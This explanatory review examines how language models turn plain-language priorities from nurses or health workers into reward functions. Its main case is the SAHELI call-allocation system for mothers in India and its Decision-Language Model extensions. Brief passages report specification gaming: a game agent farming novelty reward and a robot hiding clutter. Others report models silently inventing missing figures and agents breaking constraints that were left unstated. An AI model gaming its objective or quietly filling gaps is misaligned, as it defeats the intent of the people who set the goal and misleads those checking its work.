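# Frontline non-experts who set the goals of automated decision systems in plain language

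## What it means to set an optimizer's goal in words

Hospitals, charities and public agencies use software to decide who gets scarce resources such as phone calls, beds or caseworkers' hours. The software's optimizer searches the possible decisions for the ones that score highest on a stated measure, called its objective. For a long time, someone with technical training had to write the objective as a formula. Since about 2023, language models, the systems behind chatbots, have been turning ordinary sentences into such formulas, so a nurse or a planner can in principle set the goal by typing it. But the formula may not match what the person meant, as a small invented example shows.

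A nurse has four patients but time to phone only two. For each patient, the clinic's software estimates the gain from a call, such as the increase in the chance that the patient keeps taking a medicine. The estimates are 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, both young, and 0.20 for C and 0.10 for D, both old. By default, the optimizer maximizes the total gain, so it picks A and B. The nurse then types "Prioritize older patients". A natural way to apply this instruction is to multiply the older patients' gains by some factor before comparing, but the nurse has not said what factor to use.

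| Factor for old patients | A | B | C | D | Who gets a call | Total gain, unweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 | A and B | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A and C | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | C and D | 0.30 |

All three factors are defensible readings of the sentence. At 1.2, the instruction doesn't change who gets a call, even though the formula visibly favours older patients. At 5, both young patients lose their calls and the clinic gives up nearly half of the total gain. The result changes in jumps. C replaces B once the factor passes 1.25 and D replaces A once it passes 3, but the exact number makes no difference in between. Those thresholds come from the gain estimates, which the nurse may never have seen.

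If the nurse makes two calls every week, this week's calls change next week's situation. The objective then usually takes the form of a reward function, which assigns points to each state or action. It might give one point per week for every young patient who is taking the medicine and two for every old one. The optimizer searches for the policy that collects the most points over time, where a policy is a rule for whom to call in each situation. In the one-round version, the policy is just "call the two patients with the largest weighted gains". A common way to find a policy is reinforcement learning, in which software uses trial and error to increase the points it receives.

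### From intent to outcome

The nurse puts an intent into words, a translator turns the words into a formal objective, the optimizer turns the objective into a policy, and the policy produces an outcome for a patient. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes a gap between the ideal specification, which is what a designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. When the goal is typed in words, that gap has two parts, one between the intent and the words and another between the words and the formal objective.

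Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this part of the chain a mathematical form:

$$r^* \to M \to \hat{r}$$

Here $r^*$ stands for the designer's true preferences, $M$ for the message the designer sends, and $\hat{r}$ for the objective the software optimizes. The arrows mean that the objective depends on the preferences only through the message. So two nurses who type "Prioritize older patients" get the same formula, even if one wanted a factor of 1.2 and the other a factor of 5. A message of $k$ bits can carry at most $k$ bits of information about the preferences into the objective, so with an instruction this short, the translator has to guess the rest from background knowledge. The model also assumes that nobody adjusts the objective after seeing what it does in the environment, so it doesn't cover a nurse who looks at the call list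 and retypes the instruction.

When people put their intent into words, they may leave things out or not yet have decided them. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, doubt that users' utterances always hold enough information to translate. When the words are then turned into a formula, the translator may fill gaps without telling anyone. *OptiMind* (2025), a project on turning written problems into optimization models, found that many of the problems lacked key figures, and that OpenAI's o-series models supplied plausible values of their own while writing the formulas.

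Between formula and policy, the optimizer can find a way to score well that nobody wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 such surprises from research, some of them welcome. In one, a programmer rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching screens it had not seen before, hoping it would explore. It stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers produced new screens without end. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem, and this seems typical: Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases are benign and that designers can usually repair the objective. (Their own theorem concerns far more capable agents.)

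The last link, from policy to outcome, can fail even when every earlier link works. If D's true gain is 0.40 and the software estimates it at 0.10, a perfectly translated instruction still sends calls to the wrong people. This makes failures hard to trace. A nurse who asks for older patients and sees A and B can't tell from the list whether the factor was too low, the estimates were wrong, or the software misread the word "older".

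### Five gaps in an instruction

"Older" might mean over 60, over 75, or older than the clinic's average. *LHAW* (2026), which tests AI agents on deliberately incomplete tasks, distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from missing information. An ambiguous request can be answered completely under each of its valid readings, but a request that lacks critical information can't be answered until someone supplies that information.

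The nurse's case is missing a weight, and in real projects, too, the weight can be far from what was intended. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of health workers' calls to mothers in India. The intended formula counted the oldest group 21 times as heavily as everyone else, but the language model's first attempt counted it about 1.7 times as heavily, and its revised attempt 1.2 times.

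Some rules seem too obvious to type, such as not ringing anyone at midnight. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such constraints are missing. It took 48 computer tasks, each with a full instruction, and used a language model to help draft versions that left parts vague or absent. It judged every version against the full instruction. Agents given full instructions finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the instruction left the constraints out, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs and kept to the constraints in 4.7%, and no run did both. The benchmark deliberately included tools that would break the rules, so 4.7% is not an estimate for everyday work. The more useful finding is that completion barely changed, so someone who checks only whether the job got done would miss the violations. Full answers to every question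 the agents asked would have helped little, raising success from zero to an estimated 3.2%.

Constraints are also hard to express as weights. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that some requirements, like being on time, are flexible and others are not. If the translator writes "never call at midnight" as a penalty of five points, the optimizer will call at midnight whenever the call gains six.

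Requests can conflict outright. *OptiMind* describes a facility-planning problem whose stated aim was "minimizing costs and maximizing coverage area", although covering more area costs more money. The researchers corrected such problems by hand. Software given an uncorrected one has to choose a trade-off or turn one aim into a limit on the other. The nurse would create the same conflict by asking for both priority for older patients and the greatest total gain, since the second request alone selects A and B.

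Side effects are the hardest of these to foresee because they involve things left out of the instruction. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot told to minimize visible clutter could do well by stuffing things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. In the clinic, if a factor of 5 were applied every week, the nurse would never call A and B. If they then stopped answering the clinic altogether, the formula would miss that loss because it includes only gains from calls.

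### Saying too little and saying too much

An objective is underspecified when it allows several behaviours, some of them unwanted. Suppose the formula gives one point to any pair of calls that includes an old patient. Five of the six possible pairs tie for first place, and the optimizer may return any of them. An objective is overspecified when it contains more conditions than the intended behaviour needs. If the nurse can make two calls and wants to call C and D, "call C, call D, do not call A, do not call B" has two conditions too many.

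Rani and colleagues define both ideas precisely, relative to a target behaviour. An objective that makes the target optimal is underspecified if some other behaviour is optimal too. It is overspecified if it singles out the target but a smaller objective would also do so, where size means the number of facts in a goal or the number of non-zero entries in a reward function. Underspecification can lead to surprising behaviour, while overspecification rules out good alternatives. For example, if D's phone is dead, the four-condition version forbids the nurse from giving the spare call to A. People may tend towards the longer form when they write for machines. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long pieces of work, one participant's brief for a human colleague stuck to high-level goals, while the brief for an AI was a different kind of document.

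A formula can pass both tests and still be wrong. With a factor of 1.2, exactly one pair of calls is best. The sentence was loose, but the translator removed the looseness by choosing a number, so someone inspecting only the formula would not see it.

### How language models came to write rewards

Experts also struggle to set an optimizer's goal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their designs were sub-optimal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth et al. (2023) watched experts at work and found that they tended to judge how good each single step was, although the software maximizes the total over all steps. A language model's attempts should therefore be compared with those of specialists who make mistakes.

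*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model as a judge. The user describes the desired behaviour or gives a few examples of it. After each practice round, software describes in text what the agent did, and GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model) answers yes or no to whether this fits the user's description or examples. A yes earns one point and a no earns zero, so the objective consists of the model's answers, with no reward code. The researchers tested this on simple economic games and on a bargaining task with styles such as "versatile", and in most experiments they built the true objective themselves. They defined "versatile" as never making the same proposal twice, which is one possible meaning of the word.

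*Eureka* went further and had the language model write the formula. GPT-4 received a task description and the source code of a simulated environment, and returned reward functions as Python programs, 16 at a time. In each of five rounds, the system trained a robot policy on each reward, kept the best, gave GPT-4 a written summary of the training, and asked for improvements. The resulting rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. No frontline worker took part. The task descriptions came from the benchmarks where possible, as did the fitness score used to pick the best reward. Ma and colleagues concede that such a score may not match human intent, and one of their experiments supports this. They corrected a running humanoid through written comments alone, and most of 20 outside viewers preferred its gait to that of the version tuned to the score, although it ran a bit slower.

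By 2026 some researchers saw the formula-writing stage as nearly obsolete. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe behaviour in words and leave the code to the model, since language expresses concepts that numbers capture badly. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3, a Google model, to write reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. An extremely detailed description of the wanted reward often produced no closer match to it than no description. Unlike in *Eureka*, the model could not test its formulas in the environment, so the result isolates the link from words to objective, which looks weak even when the description is thorough. Their alternative, a form of preference elicitation, derives the reward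 weights from choices between imagined outcomes, though in these tests a formula or a language model made the choices, not a person.

### Whose intent, and who judges the match

The nurse who types the instruction is the specifier. The four patients are the affected people, and they have no part in writing it. The clinic owns the system, and its managers have already set the number of calls at two, defined "gain" as taking a medicine, and chosen which facts about patients the formula may use. The nurse can't favour people who live alone if the software doesn't record who does. In the chain that Marklund and colleagues describe, a single designer's preferences count as the truth, so a factor of 5 could match the nurse's intent exactly and still serve A and B poorly. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls for methods that let non-technical stakeholders take part.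 Participatory design, the practice of involving the people a system affects in making it, shares this aim.

Even for the specifier alone, "matches intent" is hard to measure, because someone has to supply the standard of comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared rewards with a function they had fixed in advance. Rani and colleagues showed participants a video of the behaviour to aim for. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), raters scored behaviour against written specifications they were given. All of these studies test whether a method can match a goal that someone else chose, which is useful but provides little evidence about people with goals of their own.

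In *Distill* (2026), a study of instructions to a hospital robot, one group had to obtain outcomes the researchers had set, and another chose its own. Kwon and colleagues likewise let ten users pick a negotiating style, label three examples and rate the resulting agents. Agents trained on those labels averaged 3.72 out of 5 for how well they fit the chosen style, against 1.56 for agents trained on the same labels reversed. Comparison with an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak test, but the users were at least rating the agents against a style they had chosen themselves.

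That arrangement leaves some questions open, because what people intend depends on what they believe. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) notes that people choose a reward based on their own understanding of the task, and shows that there may be no single "true" reward that holds both under that understanding and in reality. Suppose the nurse believes that C's gain is 0.22, when it is 0.20. The nurse would expect a factor of 1.2 to lift C to 0.264, just past B, so that A and C get the calls. In reality it lifts C only to 0.24, and B keeps the call. The nurse could defend either 1.2, the factor they meant, or 1.5, which produces the calls they expected.

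## Health worker calls to mothers in India

The simulated calls to mothers mentioned above are modelled on a real programme, mMitra, run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. This free service phones pregnant women and new mothers with recorded health advice until the child is a year old. Each woman chooses the language and the time of day. According to ARMMAN's *mMITRA*, the service dates from 2013 and makes nine tries at delivering every message. A separate overview, ARMMAN's *mMitra*, reports that the service has reached 3.6 million women so far.

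Many of the enrolled women stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reported that about 40% did not listen past 30 seconds in half of the calls they answered. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reported that roughly 22% drop out within three months. ARMMAN therefore has health workers phone some of the women to encourage them, answer questions and sort out practical problems. There are far more women than the workers can call, so someone has to decide who gets a call each week.

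From April 2022 a system called SAHELI made that decision. AI researchers built it with ARMMAN in a project that ran from 2020 to summer 2025 and, according to Verma and colleagues, benefited over 350,000 mothers. At the start of each week the software ranked the women, and an app divided the list among the health workers. The researchers and ARMMAN had fixed the system's objective in advance, and the workers did not type any goals. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that the system optimized listenership, which its partners also used to measure success.

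### How the system ranks mothers

SAHELI treats the weekly choice as a restless multi-armed bandit, a standard model for sharing a limited resource among many people or machines. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler with few coins must choose which arms to pull. Each mother is an arm, and a live call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because mothers' listening habits change whether or not anyone calls them.

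In any week a mother is in one of two states. She is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and not engaged otherwise. Four transition probabilities describe her: the chance that she will be engaged next week, starting from either state, with and without a call. The reward function gives one point for every engaged mother and nothing for the rest. The optimizer looks for the policy $\pi$ that collects the most points over time, given a budget of $K$ calls a week:

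$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,t}\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t} \le K$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if mother $i$ is engaged in week $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is 1 if she gets a call, and $\beta$ is a number just below 1 that makes later weeks count for less.

An exact solution is infeasible to compute for thousands of women, because they share a limited number of calls and every combination of their states is a separate situation. The usual shortcut is the Whittle index, which scores each mother separately. It is based on a hypothetical reward that the planner receives for every week it does not call a particular mother. The index is the smallest reward at which calling and not calling her are equally good, so it measures how much a call to her is worth. Each week the system calls the $K$ mothers with the highest indices.

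Suppose a health worker can call only one of two mothers, Asha and Meena, and neither is engaged with the program. The numbers are invented.

| | Asha | Meena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of engaging next week without a call ($p$) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of engaging next week with a call ($c$) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chance that she stays engaged from one week to the next ($q$) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Whittle index | 0.44 | 0.96 |

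To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a call makes no difference to a mother who is already engaged, and set $\beta$ to 0.9. For a mother who is not engaged, the index then comes to

$$W = \frac{0.9\,(c-p)}{1-0.9\,(q-p)}$$

The top line shows what the call adds next week, and the bottom line accounts for how long the effect lasts. Asha is more likely to respond, but she soon disengages again, so getting her engaged is worth only about 1.2 weeks of listening in total. Meena gets the call because getting her engaged is worth about 3.6 weeks. If the call works, Meena's index falls to zero next week and Asha is first in line.

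A woman who is very poor or very ill ranks low on the index if a call is unlikely to change her habits, because the index does not take need into account.

In practice nobody knows the transition probabilities, so a neural network estimates them from what women report when they register, such as age, education, income and who owns the phone. Verma and colleagues describe a trial that compared two ways of training this network. It divided 9,000 women into three equal groups, two of which received 300 live calls a week for six weeks. The objective was the same for both of these groups. The calls prevented 10% of the decline in listening seen in the group without calls when researchers trained the network to predict accurately, and 31% when they trained it to produce good call lists.

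An earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women showed that it matters whom the workers call. Calling the women chosen by the bandit cut the decline by 32% compared with no live calls, while calling women in a simple rotation cut it by 5%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

It is less certain whether more listening improves health. In a later survey of 1,554 women, those who had been selected by the system and called scored higher on taking calcium after the birth than similar women who had not been called (0.31 against 0.24). They also scored higher on knowing their baby's birth weight. Verma and colleagues also count a gain in taking iron as significant, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

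### From a typed priority to a reward

SAHELI's objective gives every engaged mother equal weight. Behari and colleagues write that ARMMAN has persistently struggled to shift calls towards disadvantaged groups, for example when the programme enters a new region. Their Decision-Language Model changes the reward function to address this, and the bandit then allocates calls as before.

In the two-mother example, suppose Asha belongs to a group that the health worker wants to favour, and the reward function counts her engaged weeks $w$ times. Her index becomes $0.44w$, which exceeds Meena's once $w$ passes 2.2. Raising $w$ further does not change the ranking.

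A run begins with a typed command, such as a request to "slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution". The system adds a numbered list of the recorded facts about each mother, called features, and some instructions on writing code. The language model, Google's Gemini Pro, then writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python. For each candidate, software trains a policy by reinforcement learning, with a neural network in place of the Whittle index, and simulates the calls. It then tabulates the percentage of engaged weeks that came from each group, such as women aged 51 to 60 or Hindi speakers. The language model uses these tables to pick the candidate that seems closest to the command. The chosen candidate is added to the prompt for the next pair, and the process stops after two rounds. Behari and colleagues call this choosing and rewriting "reflection".

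Unlike *Eureka*, the Decision-Language Model has no numerical score for picking the best reward, so the only check on its formulas is the language model's own reading of the command. In one published run of the "oldest" command, one candidate formula favoured everyone over 30, by 7 points to 3, and the other favoured everyone over 40, by 2.1 points to 0.1. The language model chose the second, stronger formula, under which women aged 51 to 60 contributed 31.7% of the engaged weeks, compared with 28.2% under the first. But the tables did not show how many women were in each group or what the shares would have been with no priority, and without those figures it's hard to see how any reader could tell a slight focus from a heavy one.

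To test the system, Behari and colleagues used ARMMAN's records of 7,668 mothers over seven weeks in 2022. They estimated each woman's transition probabilities and simulated her behaviour from those, with 48 women in each simulated programme. They ran 16 commands, with 200 random starting points, or seeds, for each. For every command they had also written a reference reward, their own formula for what the command meant, which the language model never saw. They scored each policy by the reference points it earned, $R$, on a scale where 0 is random calling and 1 is a policy trained directly on the reference:

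$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

SAHELI's fixed objective had an average score of 0.57. The language model's formulas averaged 0.87 without reflection and 0.93 with it. (The paper's detailed results average slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.92.) Reflection raised the score for 11 of the commands and lowered it for four.

### Good scores from wrong formulas

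Behari and colleagues conclude that language models interpret such commands accurately. The scores support this less well than they seem to, because a formula can score well without resembling the reference. Precision, for example, is the share of the features in a generated formula that also appear in the reference, so a precision of 1 means that the formula has no features that the reference lacks.

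| Command | Precision with reflection | Score, fixed objective | Score, no reflection | Score with reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest women | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Women with little education | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Women without their own phone | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Afternoon calls, registered through a charity | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
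| "Technically challenged" | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Precision ranged from 0.04 to 0.97 across all 16 commands and both versions of the system, although Behari and colleagues describe it as consistently high. Even with reflection, it was 0.54 or below for half the commands. The correlation between precision and the score across the 16 commands was also close to zero.

The researchers use "technically challenged" as a label for a vaguer request. The command told the language model to infer technical problems in reaching a woman's phone that might mark her as at risk, and to give such women slight preference. In the reference reward, these are women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. That is a sensible guess, but the command could also mean other women, such as those whose calls often fail to connect.

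In one published run, the language model chose a formula that gave every engaged woman 1 point, with 5 extra for those under 21, 4 for those in their twenties, 3 for Gujarati speakers and 2 for women using a family phone. So a 25-year-old with her own phone scored 5 points, and a 35-year-old who relied on her husband's phone scored 1. Gujarati speakers contributed no engaged weeks in that simulation. The rejected formula was closer to the reference, since it favoured women between 31 and 50 who used someone else's phone. But the outcome tables for the two formulas were nearly identical, so the language model had very little basis for choosing between them. Women with their own phones contributed 33.8% of the engaged weeks under the chosen formula and 34.7% under the rejected one.

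In another example, the formula favoured women who used their husband's phone and had registered through a charity, ARMMAN, or a public health centre. Those three routes add up to 100% in the published outcome tables, so the registration condition was probably redundant. The formula also left out women who used a family phone.

The command still scored 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that the language model may have found substitute features that correlate with the right ones. Another, simpler reason is probably that the same goal can be written with different features. The command about women without their own phone has the same reference reward and clear wording, but its precision was only 0.11. A formula that favours everyone *not* listed as owning her phone would pick out the same women as the reference but share no feature with it, so its precision would be zero. Low precision can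 therefore mean that the model misread the command or that it expressed a correct reading differently, and the published numbers don't separate the two.

These two commands also allow a rough check on the noise. The fixed objective should score the same on both, since neither it nor the reference changes, but it scored 0.50 on one and 0.64 on the other. Small differences between commands are therefore weak evidence.

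The "oldest women" command has a different problem. The weight on the oldest group is 21 in the reference but 1.2 in an example of the language model's revised formula. The command scored 0.99, but the 1.2 formula probably didn't score that high by itself. The fixed objective, which amounts to a factor of 1, scored 0.41, and moving from 1 to 1.2 is unlikely to close nearly the whole gap. The 0.99 is an average over 200 seeds, and the formulas varied. If they had all used only the oldest age group, precision would have been 1, not 0.54. Behari and colleagues don't report a separate score for the 1.2 formula.

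Still, as with the nurse's four patients, very different weights can lead to much the same calls. In the published runs, for a command favouring middle-aged Marathi speakers, one candidate formula counted the favoured women 36 times as heavily as the rest, while the other counted them twice as heavily and left out women in their forties. Marathi speakers contributed 83.1% of the engaged weeks under the first formula and 81.7% under the second. Small samples can also hide differences between formulas. If none of the 48 simulated women is over 50, which seems likely fairly often in a programme for new mothers, a weight on that group has no effect.

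So a good score shows that the calls suited the reference, but it is little evidence that the formula would work with other women or a different number of calls. The score's value also depends on the reference being right, which there is some reason to doubt. All 16 commands asked for a "slight" preference, and all 16 reference rewards used the factor of 21. A factor of 1.2 is arguably a better reading of "slight", since a health worker who asked for a slight preference for older women would probably be startled to learn that one of them now counted as much as 21 others.

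The language model may also have copied the numbers in its rewards from its prompt. The sample prompt that Behari and colleagues publish includes a worked example about women who are older and rich. Its answer gives 0.1 points to any engaged woman and 2 more to those aged 51 to 60 in the top income bracket. Every reference reward has the same form and uses the same two numbers. For the "oldest women" command, the example also shows which age bracket counts as old.

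### Whose priorities the test measured

The researchers wrote both the commands and the reference rewards, so a score of 0.93 measures agreement with the researchers. They worked with ARMMAN to keep the commands close to what health experts want, which makes the test more realistic, but no health worker typed a command, looked at a formula or said whether the resulting calls were what they had in mind. All the tests were simulations, and all the commands were in English. Behari and colleagues say the system needs tests in Indian languages and ethically approved field tests before anyone uses it. They also expect health experts to watch the outcome tables and step in when a command is unclear.

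The reward function can only use recorded features, a limit that a better language model would not remove. The features open to the language model covered age, language, education, income, phone ownership, preferred call time and the organisation that registered the woman. ARMMAN doesn't record caste or religion, and the researchers chose to leave out pregnancy history, so a health worker could not have prioritised women with a previous difficult pregnancy, however clearly they wrote the goal. ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) says that mMitra had reached over 5,000 women in Pune by March 2026 and had identified more than 2,400 of them as high-risk. High-risk status is surely one of the first things a health worker would want to use.

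The same limit affects the "technically challenged" command. According to Verma and colleagues, ARMMAN's database stores the reasons why automated calls fail. These reasons are the most direct evidence of trouble reaching a phone, but they were not on the language model's list. The model had to infer such trouble from age, education and phone ownership, and it had no way to report that the reasons for failed calls were missing.

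Women could lose out because of a typed priority they don't know exists. They have some protection, since all enrolled women keep receiving the recorded messages and any of them can request a live call by ringing a free number and hanging up. Behari and colleagues also intend their system only for calls beyond the usual ones. But a woman who has stopped listening to the messages is perhaps the least likely to ask for a call.

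### Tools meant for health workers

The closest thing to a product is a dashboard that *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents as a way for health workers to adapt call lists to their communities. A worker types a preference, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". In the background, the Decision-Language Model proposes four reward functions and simulates each ten times. The demonstration uses records of 2,100 women and simulates 12 weeks with 210 calls a week.

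To make this fast enough for live use, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the neural network with the Whittle index and stored the indices for reuse. The stored indices can be reused because the language model's formulas often look different but give most women the same reward, which fits the earlier test. The two changes made the system about five times faster.

The dashboard's main advance is a set of charts that show how calls and engagement are distributed across groups of women, with the results under the fixed objective for comparison. A worker who asked for older women to be prioritized can therefore see whether they would get more calls than under that objective. The language model did not have this information in the published runs of the original system. The charts could reveal a weight that is too small to change anything, or one so large that everyone else loses their calls.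 They would be less help if the software misinterpreted a word. For example, if it took "older" to mean over 50 when the worker meant over 35, the chart would show a rise for the oldest group, and the worker could think the request had been met.

These judgements are based on the system's design. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues describe a technology demonstration and report no trial with health workers, so nobody knows whether workers would read the charts correctly or notice a bad formula.

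Later research has tried to make the translation faster and more consistent. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out that charities often can't send sensitive data to a commercial language model, and that repeated simulation is slow. They trained a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write good reward functions directly. To get examples of better and worse functions, they generated 20 candidates for each of 190 commands of the kind a health worker might give. They then simulated the results and compared 50 pairs per command, for a total of 9,500 comparisons.

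Human judges would have cost too much, so another language model, GPT-4o mini, made all the comparisons. Kim and colleagues asked it about each pair ten times to see how sure it was. Their training method then leans against the model's current opinion, by an amount that depends on the judge's uncertainty. If $q$ is the share of the ten answers that favour one formula, the method shifts $q$ by up to

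$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the degree of caution. With $\rho$ at 0.1, a five-to-five split moves by 0.16, a nine-to-one split by 0.09, and a unanimous verdict not at all. The trained model ends up with strong opinions only where the judge had them.

Measured again by the reference rewards from Behari and colleagues, the best version of the small model scored 5,797 points, compared with 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model running on the larger Gemini 2.0. Ordinary training without the caution resulted in a score of 5,465.

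In the same experiment, the researchers deliberately flipped preferences in the comparisons with a probability of 0.3. Oddly, every version of the small model then did better on this measure, and the best reached 5,905. Kim and colleagues think that the judge's answers were already very noisy and that the extra noise kept the model from memorizing their quirks. If so, the judge often gave inconsistent or wrong answers about which formula matched a command. The Decision-Language Model also relies on a language model to make this kind of choice.

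Caution also changes how the software handles ambiguous words. Given a request to favour midday calls and women registered through a charity, the ordinarily trained model included both the 10:30 to 12:30 slot and the 12:30 to 3 slot, while the cautious model included only the later one. Kim and colleagues present the narrower reading as safer. It is safer against noise in the training data, but it gives no priority to women who had asked for calls at noon, and the worker who typed "midday" may well have meant to include them.

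*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) derives a reward function from example call schedules rather than from wording. Public health experts state goals for the population as a whole, and an algorithm generates example schedules that would meet them. Software then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function under which those schedules make sense. The rationale is that no human can judge which of thousands of women most deserves a call. Experts who work at the population level never have to pick a weight like 1.2 or 21. But their goals reflect a view of the whole programme, while PRIORITY2REWARD aims to bring in people who know a particular community.

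As of late 2026, no published account appears to describe health workers using or testing any of these tools. The 2026 review of SAHELI mentions steering by language model only as a line of research that the project inspired. ARMMAN's newer AI work is for mothers rather than health workers. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered Chatbot Launched to Provide 24/7 Health Support to Women* describes a Mumbai service with more than 1,300 users that answers mothers' questions in Hindi and Marathi.

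The nearest evidence from the field concerns a call system in which health workers don't type goals. In *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues, including a co-author from ARMMAN, observed an Indian maternal health programme as it introduced AI to allocate calls. They found it complicated to determine who benefits from the calls, when to call, and how to manage the work shared between people and software. A text box would let health workers express a view on who benefits, but a reward function over recorded features can't settle the timing of calls or the division of work, which depend on how ARMMAN runs the programme.

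## Instructions that favour two groups at once

A health worker who types "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" has named two groups that must share one supply of calls. Some women belong to both groups and others to only one, and the request doesn't rank them. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) treat such a request as a choice between competing goals. Their system, which builds on the Decision-Language Model, makes that choice explicit. They worked with records from ARMMAN, and again wrote all the requests and decided what counted as success themselves.

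### What "and" does to the reward

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues give two possible formulas for a request of this kind. Let $L$ be 1 for a low-income woman and 0 for anyone else, let $O$ be 1 for an older woman and 0 for anyone else, and let $s$ be 1 in a week when the woman is engaged. One formula multiplies the conditions and the other adds them:

$$R_{\times} = s \cdot L \cdot O \qquad\qquad R_{+} = s \cdot L + s \cdot O$$

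With multiplication, a woman counts only if she is both poor and older, so a poor 20-year-old and a better-off 45-year-old both count for nothing. With addition, each of those two is worth one point a week, and a woman in both groups is worth two. Both formulas give no points for a woman in neither group, which seems harsher than "prioritize" implies. A milder version, included in the examples in the paper's prompts, gives one point for every engaged woman and extra points for those in the favoured groups.

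Suppose a health worker can call two of the four women below. The numbers are invented. A woman's Whittle index rises in proportion to her points.

| | Low income | Older | Index, fixed objective | Multiplying | Adding | One point for all, plus one per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela | yes | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kavita | yes | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sunita | no | yes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
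| Pooja | no | no | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Who gets a call | | | Pooja and Sunita | Leela and any one other | Sunita and Leela | Sunita and Kavita |

Each formula produces a different call list. Multiplying makes the second call random, because the other three women all score zero. Leela, the only woman in both groups, gets no call under the mildest formula, because a call does little to change her listening.

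Repeating the word "beneficiaries" suggests that the health worker means two groups, so adding is the more natural reading. The language model doesn't always interpret such requests that way. One sample prompt asks for a focus on young mothers and also on those with low education, but both candidate formulas reward only women who are young *and* have little education. Their outcome tables are identical, so choosing between them makes no difference. This may result from the language model's instructions, which reuse the original Decision-Language Model's "older and rich" example, where the answer requires both conditions. That suits a phrase describing one group, but it's a poor guide for a request that names two.

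Adding the conditions doesn't guarantee an even split either. Each group gets one point per engaged week, but the optimizer sends calls where they earn the most points. If older women respond better to calls, they can receive nearly all the calls.

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues plotted candidate formulas by how much each one helped the two favoured groups. The best candidates form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no other candidate is better for one group without being worse for the other. The Decision-Language Model sometimes chose a formula at an extreme of the frontier, which strongly favoured one group. In many other cases it chose a formula that was not on the frontier at all, and some of these harmed a group that the request was meant to help.

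### Scoring each clause separately

In the Social Choice Language Model, a system by Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, a language model still writes the formulas but no longer makes the final choice. Gemini Pro writes four candidate formulas in each of five rounds of reflection, and all 20 stay in the pool.

Ordinary software then splits the request into its clauses, such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries" and "prioritize older beneficiaries", and gives every candidate a score on each. To do this, it first runs the Decision-Language Model on each clause alone, which produces a yardstick formula for that clause. It then simulates the calls that a candidate would lead to and counts the points they earn under the yardstick. The score is the change relative to SAHELI's fixed objective:

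$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points under the candidate} - \text{points under the fixed objective}}{\text{points under the fixed objective}}$$

A cheaper version skips the yardsticks and has a language model rate each candidate from 1 to 5 on each clause.

Finally, a rule chosen by the user combines the scores and selects a winner. The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Here the formulas are the candidates and the clauses are the voters. But one person typed all the clauses, so the method doesn't give the women themselves a vote.

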